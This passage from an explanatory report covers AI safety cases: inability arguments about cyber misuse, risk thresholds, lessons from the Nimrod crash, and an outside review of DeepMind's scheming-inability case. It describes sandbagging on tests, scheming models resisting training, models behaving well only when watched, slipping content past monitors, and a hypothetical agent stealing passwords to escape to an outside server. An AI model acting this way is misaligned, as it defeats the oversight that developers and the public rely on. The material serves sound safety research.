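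Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that does not exist yet. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. It lists two defeaters: harm may spread faster than the company can respond, and the company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its product. This part of the case leaves open that the model might be capable of a novel attack and depends on the company's reaction, so it is not really an inability argument.

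Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting the claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. Adelard's rules allow that only for straightforward claims, which this one is not. Barrett and colleagues sketch what an argument could look like. In their hypothetical version, the company detects any new type of attack and takes the model offline within seven days, and no past attack of a new type caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. Writing the argument out makes its weaknesses easier to see. Past attacks by humans may be a poor guide to attacks that use AI, and staff might not follow the emergency plan under pressure. Barrett and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that it is strong.

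Next, Larkfield chooses test tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can score the result. One set of exercises tests whether Heron can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The scores mean little without a human baseline. Larkfield could ask data analysts and junior security workers to attempt the same exercises using only internet search, and set the danger level based on their results. However, these volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

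The template lists two defeaters for the choice of tasks. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and scoring tasks separately may miss what the model can do when it combines skills. Outsiders can reduce the first problem by checking the choice of tasks. Combined skills are harder to assess, because a user may complete the step at which Heron fails.

Larkfield must then show that its testers drew out the model's full ability, since a low score may only mean that they did not try hard enough. Thorough testers vary the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of success. They continue until more effort brings little improvement. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker, because a state will do far more than a data analyst to improve a model. Two defeaters are that outsiders may keep their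 improvements secret and that a state may have better training data, such as a private collection of software flaws. Larkfield can respond by setting the danger level low enough to leave a margin.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model further on successful examples gives some assurance against this, because a model that can do the task will usually start doing it. A scheming model, one that hides its aims from its developers, might resist the training, which would undermine this assurance. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception.

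Finally, Larkfield infers that the risk is below its threshold. Heron scored below the apprentice level on adequate tasks after a thorough effort, so it does not give uplift to a non-expert. Similar results for the other risk models, together with the claim about novel attacks, lead to the top claim. The defeater at this step is that risks can add up, so twenty risk models may each be acceptable alone but unacceptable together. The template relies on the assumption that this does not happen.

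Barrett and colleagues estimated how serious the named defeaters are by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts and revise their forecasts over several rounds. The forecasts gave seven of the eight defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of holding, and the eighth, a scheming model that resists further training, a 19% chance. Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is reproducible, but this does not show that the estimates are accurate. Barrett and colleagues expected that more work on the case would remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

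### What the numbers can support

The figures in this part are illustrative. Suppose beginners using Heron make 60 independent attempts to break into a practice network, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 5%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this bound.

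An attacker who can keep trying may well succeed even if each attempt has only a 5% chance of success. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%. Larkfield would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound on the success rate to one in a thousand.

The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If the 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six exercises, and tries at the same exercise always succeeded or failed together, Larkfield would have only six independent results, and the upper bound would be about 39%.

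Larkfield must also combine its confidence in different parts of the case. Suppose it has 0.95 confidence that the exercises represent the listed attacks, 0.9 that the danger level is right, and 0.9 that the testers drew out Heron's full ability. If these sub-claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77.

The three sub-claims may well not be independent, since the same hurried team could have made mistakes in all of them. But however they depend on each other, the probability that all three are true is at least 0.75. The doubts about them are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.25 in the worst case, where they never overlap. In the best case they overlap completely, and the probability is 0.9, the confidence in the weakest sub-claim. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the general form of these limits, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding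 bounds, and notes that the lower bound quickly becomes useless. With four parts at 0.75 each, it is zero.

Long cases therefore need very high confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues found that, in a fragment of the cyber template with just seven components, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, such as a claim that executives would shut a model down. They used a method from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which combines strict reasoning with a systematic search for defeaters. Its developers attach little significance to the absolute figures and recommend using them for comparisons, for example to find where more work would help most. Practitioners are more sceptical. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 viewed such numerical methods negatively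 and only one viewed them positively.

Both 0.77 and 0.75 are figures for the probability that the three sub-claims are true. They apply to the top claim only if true sub-claims guarantee it, which requires a complete list of hazards. Suppose Larkfield never considered the free hacking tools that the hobbyist used in the hospital break-in. Heron could then be dangerous even if Larkfield's exercises represented the listed attacks perfectly, its danger level was right and its testers were thorough. More tests of the listed attacks would not reveal the omission.

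Larkfield could add a fourth sub-claim, that its list of attacks is complete, and give it a probability of 0.8. The lower limit would then fall from 0.75 to 0.55. But the 0.8 would be little more than a guess, because testers can't count failures on attacks that aren't on the list. Developers often make completeness an assumption instead. SCSC's standard uses "All credible hazards have been identified" as its example of an assumption, and Goemans and colleagues assume without evidence that they have found all the key reasons testers might underestimate a model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats an incomplete list of hazards as a defeater in its own right, so a reviewer at least has to consider it.

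Monitoring after release is the usual answer to unknown hazards, but Barrett and colleagues point out that a company cannot be sure its monitoring will notice a hazard it has not imagined, and cannot assess the risk of missing it. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, by arguing that society could withstand or recover from an attack whatever its cause.

### When the model is capable

By late 2026, an inability argument for cyber misuse no longer held for the most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in June, states that without safeguards, Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". This contradicts the template's central claim, which has to hold even without safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models under test found a previously unknown software flaw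 and reached another company's systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released.

Inability arguments are still possible for weaker models and for some other harms. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. So one model may need different kinds of argument for different harms. If Heron were as capable as these models, Larkfield would have to abandon its inability argument for cyber misuse, though perhaps not for novel weapons.

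In an early proposal for AI safety cases, published in 2024, Clymer and colleagues describe three arguments that a developer could use when it can no longer show that a model is incapable of causing a particular harm. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the model from causing the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but will consistently behave well. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have already proved credible. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to need these stronger arguments as models become more capable.

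Context matters much more in control arguments. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A safety case for Fable has to show that its safeguards work, while one for Mythos has to show that the company gives access to the right people. Both cases also depend on the company keeping the weights secure.

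Evidence that safeguards work is weaker than good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If skilled testers with every advantage cannot get a model to do something dangerous, how users phrase their requests matters little. Safeguards, however, have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them, including by methods that testers have not thought of. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards, for Fable 5.1. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people looked and how closely they resembled real attackers.

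Companies also change safeguards after testing them. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests, and said it was working to reduce these mistakes. Each adjustment may let through something the earlier version blocked, so the developer has to check whether its safety case still holds.

Safeguards against misuse by customers also do not show whether the model itself would act harmfully. For that, a developer needs evidence about the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from such evidence that severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that affect a model's behaviour everywhere) is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, an analysis of the training itself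 and an assessment of the model's behaviour. Individually, these show only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are diverse. Barrett and colleagues explain that a second piece of evidence adds most when the first gave little reason to expect it. If one problem could produce all the reassuring results, more results of the same kind add little.

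If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests reveals little about what it will do elsewhere. A badly disposed model that recognised every test would pass them just as a well-disposed one would, so adding more tests would not distinguish the two. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. When measuring capabilities, testers can train a model to try its hardest, but no equivalent training reveals how it would behave if it thought nobody was watching. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming avoids relying on its models' dispositions by arguing that they lack the abilities scheming would require.

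Confidence in a model's dispositions can also change after release. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

### What "safe enough" can mean

Every safety case needs a standard for its top claim. Technical standards such as ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software specify how much evidence a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers have to decide how much evidence is enough.

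A numerical threshold, such as the one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration, is the clearest standard. A regulator could apply it to every company, and people could debate openly whether it is strict enough. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold, "unacceptable" risk, for their template because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a number would look more rigorous than the evidence justifies. The drawback is that people can interpret "unacceptable" very differently.

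The chance that the safety case is wrong also matters a great deal when the threshold is strict. Suppose Larkfield is 77% confident that Heron's yearly risk is below one in ten million, and that if the case is wrong, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall yearly risk is then about one in 4,300, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer may do better to make a weaker claim that it can be more confident in.

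Another standard, central to British safety regulation, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". As Feakins and colleagues describe it, a company first tries to eliminate each hazard, then reduces the likelihood or severity of those that remain. It may stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If another month of testing would cost Larkfield little compared with the risk it might remove, Larkfield has to do the testing, even if Heron already meets a numerical target.

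This standard keeps pressure on companies to improve without requiring an exact figure for the total risk, though it still requires some estimate of how much each measure would help. On its own, it sets no maximum level of risk, so a company could take every reasonable measure and still have a very dangerous model. Measures can also have side effects. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training a model on human feedback, which can reduce dangerous answers but make the model more inclined to flatter its users. Someone has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk and sign for it.

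A developer can also compare its model with those already released, as the EU Code does when it exempts "similarly safe" models from outside evaluation. This comparison is easier to test than an absolute risk, because testers can give both models the same exercises. It is also relevant because withholding Heron may prevent little harm if attackers can already use an equally capable model.

But the older model may never have been safe enough, and small increases in risk accumulate. If each release were 10% riskier than the last and every developer considered that similar enough, the tenth release after the original would carry about 2.6 times the original's risk. Comparing every new model with one fixed reference model would prevent this drift, if someone had first shown by another standard that the reference model was safe enough.

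## What makes a safety case good or bad in older industries

A safety case can follow every convention for setting out an argument and still be worthless. The best-documented example comes from military aviation. After an aircraft caught fire, killing everyone on board, an independent inquiry compared its safety case with the aircraft itself.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. They turned for Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013) explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire, because it was in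 a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

The government asked Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, got into a compartment low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air pipe. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had brought the fuel and the heat together. According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the government set up after the review, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that lit it both worked as designed. An engineer checking each component for faults would have found nothing wrong with either, so somebody had to consider them together, and safety cases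 exist largely to make sure that somebody does.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, responded that the cause of the crash "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt is reasonable because most of the wreckage disappeared, but the safety case contained clear errors regardless of how the fuel escaped.

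From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's ran from 2001 to 2005, and BAE Systems charged several hundred thousand pounds for its share. A project team at the Ministry of Defence was the customer, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air pipe, was both. The review found that the company had deliberately not told its customer how much was unfinished. The customer could have found out by reading the reports carefully, but did not. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

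The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself. H73, the fatal hazard, had been listed but not assessed, and the team classed it as "tolerable" without a proper examination. Haddon-Cave has since said that the ministry outsourced the safety case entirely to the manufacturer, but according to his own report, the ministry's staff made the last mistake.

The safety case also contained statements that were untrue. The Military Aviation Authority lists several:

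- The authors wrote that the compartment had fire detection and suppression. It had neither.
- They wrote that the hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started. In fact it ran throughout the flight, to supply an air-conditioning system.
- They relied on insulation around the hot pipes that had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had one a fortnight.

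The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected much of this, but they had no part in writing the safety case and very few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave attributed the carelessness mainly to an assumption by everyone involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as a matter of writing down what they already knew. The project team was also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes a logistics organisation preoccupied with cutting its costs by 20%. In 1998 an internal team warned that shrinking resources threatened the safety of the Nimrod fleet, but others in the ministry dismissed the warning as "emotive comment". The project team's leader gave the safety case too little attention, and a relatively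 junior person managed it. Haddon-Cave thought the pressure to save money partly explained these failures but did not excuse them.

### Twelve shortcomings

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, repeats twelve shortcomings that Haddon-Cave had found in military safety cases generally. They concern who writes a safety case, what goes into it, how people use it and how auditors check it.

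Project teams routinely paid outside consultants to write safety cases. Some of these consultants had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about, while the people who flew and maintained it contributed little or nothing. The cost was often out of proportion to the risks, partly because consultants who knew little about an aircraft could still charge for a long report. Haddon-Cave reported that authors added length for "invoice justification" and to give reports a "thud factor".

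Britain's railways had faced the same problem. Two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in October 1999, killing 31 people, according to a UK government summary. A senior railway inspector told Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Executives said they had been surprised by how much their own employees could add.

Half of the twelve shortcomings are about the text of the safety cases. They were too long and obscurely worded, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, they often consisted of decades-old design documents, and they ignored how the aircraft had aged since. They were also written to argue that the aircraft was safe, when they should have examined how it might not be.

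Long safety cases do harm because they hide problems. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose list of seven "traps" Haddon-Cave recommended, described how this happens in a diagram. The writer claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and cites the hazard log as evidence. The claim looks complete, and only a reader who opens the log will find that it isn't. The Nimrod's records, for example, showed in 2004 that 40% of the hazards were still open.

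Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, warns its inspectors about subtler flaws in safety cases. An author may assume early on, without support, that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and then treat this as a fact in later chapters. Authors may also defer a problem they should have solved to a plan for future work with no firm date. ONR calls the general tendency a "good news culture". It notes that when authors fall back on expert judgement, it usually favours the claim, though honest judgement would sometimes go against it.

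A good safety case stays in use, but many organisations wrote theirs only to comply with a rule, in a repetitive format that required little thought, and then left them unused. The full Nimrod safety case was available on one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". If the safety case had been in active use, someone would have been responsible for working out what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet.

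Kelly adds a fault that is not among Haddon-Cave's twelve, which is writing the safety case after the design is settled. If engineers find something alarming at that stage, they have to choose between an expensive redesign, limits on how the system is used, and what Kelly calls an "apologetic" safety case. In an apologetic case, they concede that a part doesn't quite work as intended and then look for reasons why that is acceptable.

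**Audit.** Haddon-Cave's remaining complaint is that auditors looked at process rather than substance. The clearest evidence again comes from Ladbroke Grove, where Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told Cullen that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. Auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate for the circumstances. Holden suggested that some lacked the skill and others thought their job was only to check compliance with a safety case that had already passed. Illinois's audits of AI developers, due from 2028, give auditors much the same narrow job.

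Railtrack, the company that ran the railway's infrastructure, set safety standards and assessed the train operators' safety cases. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, Cullen also thought this role inappropriate for a commercial organisation that had other dealings with the same operators.

Weak inspection also occurs outside complex engineering. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of illness. His hazard plan listed awards he had not won and physically impossible cooling times, and it left out the bought-in products whose mishandling caused the outbreak. Environmental health officers inspected the business and noticed none of these problems.

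### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted it to stop outsourcing them to industry and to give front-line crews and maintainers a major part in writing them. Each type of aircraft would have one document for its whole life, owned by the regulator and backed by a single register of risks. He proposed calling this a "risk case", to remind everyone that its purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He said it should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

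The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary set out plans for a military aviation authority and changes to airworthiness management, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*. The new authority's audits still found that people poorly understood how to develop a robust safety case and what to do with it. Too many safety cases contained evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim. In 2016 a research report that the authority commissioned still recommended better definitions and regulation. An organisation can evidently adopt the right principles and still produce weak safety cases for years.

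The advice to write safety cases in-house also has a drawback. Insiders know the system, but their careers and budgets depend on it, and it was insiders who classified H73 as tolerable. AI developers already write their own safety arguments, so they are more likely to lack objectivity about their product than knowledge of it.

### Whether arguing for safety invites bias

Haddon-Cave believed that a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* summarises her view that asking for such an argument invites confirmation bias, because people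 look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

Two equally honest engineers will notice different things in the same aircraft compartment if one has to show that a fire there would be harmless and the other has to work out how a fire could destroy the aircraft. The first will look for safeguards, while the second will look for fuel, heat and gaps in the insulation. The Nimrod safety case recorded a fire suppression system that wasn't there, which is the sort of mistake to expect from people who are looking for reassurance. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

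Leveson also observed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil exploration, have had much higher accident rates than others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. It is weaker than her point about bias, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules. A fair test would compare similar operations with and without safety cases.

Defenders of safety cases have three main replies to the charge of bias. One is to change what a safety case claims. John McDermid and Kelly, both at York, argued that because no system is absolutely safe, authors should claim that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not. This makes admitting a weakness part of the author's job. It would not have been enough for the Nimrod, though, because calling H73 tolerable already meant claiming that the risk was under control.

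Another reply is to record defeaters (doubts about the argument), so that a reviewer can see which remain unanswered. But a biased author will tend to think of objections that are easy to answer, so the list is more useful when other people can add to it.

The remaining reply is to assign someone else to attack the safety case. This is the most promising of the three because it doesn't depend on authors overcoming their own bias, and Kelly thought safety cases could not work without it. He noted that organisations readily see the need for people who can write a safety case but often forget the need for people who can criticise one.

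The Nimrod did have an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but it made no difference. QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. The project team also failed to properly appoint a safety adviser to audit the work. A critic therefore needs a clear brief, time to read, and the willingness to refuse to sign. Haddon-Cave wanted everyone involved to keep asking questions such as "Can you show me?" The aircraft had no fire suppression system, and anyone who had asked to see it would have found that out.

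### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has established whether safety cases reduce accidents. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by the York safety case researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, reviews the literature and calls the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study of their effectiveness, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA in 2017, relied on earlier publications and interviews with practitioners. Accounts of large projects that used safety cases are, according to the review, "little more than detailed anecdotes".

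The rarity of accidents is only one reason there is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. No company will build the same system twice to see whether the version with a safety case is safer, and companies seldom share their safety cases with researchers. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods lack this kind of evidence too. They would rather ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

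Writing a safety case takes time away from other safety work. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. In such a culture, a safety case does more harm than good.

Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a structured argument, a detailed log of hazards, and the standard documents that an existing technical rule requires. Researchers would then count software-related safety events over five years. A more rigorous argument might plausibly make little difference to conventional braking software but reduce incidents in software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground. This is only a hypothesis, but if novelty matters in this way, frontier AI is a better candidate for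 safety cases than most of the systems that already have them.

They also say such research might conclude, for example, that safety cases help only when the people writing them expect a regulator to review them rigorously. Nobody has tested this either, although the Nimrod case fits it well.

Two other studies suggest caution about what a regulator can get from a safety case. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed how six British industries use safety cases to see whether healthcare should do the same. They argued that safety cases might be more useful to hospitals for setting out risks than for proving to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. In a 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined proposals for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and found little evidence that these methods give trustworthy results.

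### A checklist

Without accident figures, readers have to judge a safety case by features they can check. ONR's guide lists eight broad qualities a safety case should have, including being intelligible, valid and balanced. The features below are narrower, and each comes from a failure described above. A safety case that lacks several of them deserves little trust, though one that has them all could still omit a hazard nobody had imagined.

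| What to look for | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| People who operate and maintain the system helped to write the safety case and can easily consult it | Very few staff at RAF Kinloss knew that the Nimrod's existed |
| A reviewer has checked a sample of its factual statements against the real system, as it is now | The authors described a fire suppression system that the compartment did not have |
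| Its estimates match operating records | The authors expected one leak in a million flying hours, while the fleet had one a fortnight |
| The summary lists every unresolved hazard, with a person responsible and a date | BAE Systems left 40% of hazards open, and its customer signed without knowing |
| Whenever the authors lower the rating of a risk, they give the new evidence | The project team classed H73 as "tolerable" without a proper assessment |
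| The worst hazards come first and get the most space | Authors gave trivial and catastrophic hazards equal treatment |
| The authors state the weakest points of the argument and what would prove it wrong | Everyone assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" |
| An independent critic has read all of it, judged the argument itself and left written objections, with the authors' answers | QinetiQ signed without reading the reports, and rail auditors followed paper trails |
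| The authors have revised it after incidents, including incidents in similar systems | A duct ruptured in another Nimrod in 2004, and the fire risk stayed in place |
| The authors can name a design or operating decision that it changed | Engineers wrote "apologetic" safety cases for designs they could no longer alter |

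## What outside reviewers have found in AI developers' safety cases and risk reports

Outsiders have examined only a few AI safety arguments in depth. Six reviewers analyzed a safety case from Google DeepMind, working almost entirely from public documents. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about its own models, with access to unpublished material from Anthropic.

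### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind made an inability argument about scheming, claiming that Gemini could not cause severe harm even if it secretly had harmful aims.

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One was stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, because the model would face the same kind of oversight as employees. The other was basic situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind then argued that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Its evidence came from five tests of stealth, such as covering its tracks or getting forbidden content past a monitor, and eleven tests of situational awareness.

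*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) assessed this argument using the Assurance 2.0 method. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence each other. Two of them then went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch and criticising the other's list of defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument). The team also independently worked out how Gemini might cause severe harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, following Leveson's advice on countering confirmation bias.

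The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise they relied on published documents, which left some basic questions unanswered. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it as research. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search. The paper had no hazard log or target for acceptable risk, and it did not explain how the human oversight its argument depends on would work.

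### The flaws they found

The main claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is broader than its argument, which covers only harm through scheming. The reviewers describe a scenario in which a researcher tests an AI agent using a privileged account and an open internet connection, and the agent copies passwords and sets itself up on an outside server. They thought stealth and situational awareness would help the agent, but that it might escape without either. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test reached another company's systems suggests that such escapes are realistic.

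The reviewers also doubted that a model would be safe if it lacked only one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. A stealthy model with little situational awareness might find what it needs to know in its instructions. A model that understood its situation but was poor at stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If the reviewers are right, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both abilities.

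The weakest premise is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from it that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertions. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

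These examples are less decisive than they look, because both were accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can cause enormous damage if it passes through a trusted channel, and a scheming model could try to make such a change. The reviewers add that an AI system can work faster than employees and produce more than anyone can check, so oversight that works for people may not work for it.

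The tests supported narrower conclusions than DeepMind drew. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They considered only two of the five stealth tests informative and thought two others counted weakly against DeepMind. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Overall, the reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

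A model might also fail such tests on purpose. DeepMind listed this as a limitation but gave no reason to rule it out. The omission is especially damaging here because a model capable of scheming would be able to hide its abilities and would have a reason to do so.

How serious these flaws are depends on what DeepMind used the safety case for. The reviewers judged it as the basis for deploying a system that could do great damage, and it falls well short of that standard. It is much stronger as a research paper. The reviewers praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests, and DeepMind had already noted half of the 20 defeaters they list. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field. None of their findings shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

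Some of the reviewers' complaints also reflect the method they chose. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped develop Assurance 2.0 and co-wrote the notation guidance they applied. Breaching that guidance is a less serious fault than relying on an unsupported premise, which would be a problem in any format.

### Time and information

The review appeared in April 2026, eleven months after the safety case. DeepMind had expected its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, so the review came too late to affect a decision about them. The reviewers accept that companies will want faster answers. They think closer contact with DeepMind would have helped, because they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material instead of spending much of their time reconstructing it.

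Most of their advice to developers is about what to hand over:

- the decision that the safety case is meant to support, and the exact system and setting it covers;
- the hazard log, the remaining risks and the reasons for accepting them;
- full details of the tests, including how the developer set the pass marks and what it did to detect deliberate failure;
- the parts of the argument it trusts least, and the changes that would invalidate it;
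- logs of the model's behaviour and, ideally, access to the model so that reviewers can run their own tests.

The outside reviewers want developers to answer challenges over several rounds. If a company must keep something secret, it should say that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. They also recommend naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because the company is responsible for the decision and people are uncomfortable criticising individuals.

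The main advice for reviewers is to analyse the hazards before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't overlook the same things. Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh each piece of evidence formally, by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The exercise made them think carefully, but they did not find the results directly useful.

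### Whether AI safety cases follow engineering practice

Researchers usually justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their long use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this reasoning works only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods as well as the term, which they think most AI work has not done. They object that developers start their safety cases too late and attach evidence to claims without arguing that it supports them. They also criticise proposals to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They reject the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable models, because they think an opaque and powerful model depends even more on the organisation around it.

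Much of this criticism fits DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind tested a finished model and did not argue from any decision made during training. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found evidence attached directly to claims, and they argue in one of their counter-cases that test results cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation, such as who can veto a release. The two groups of critics share a background in safety engineering, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between critics with different training would be.

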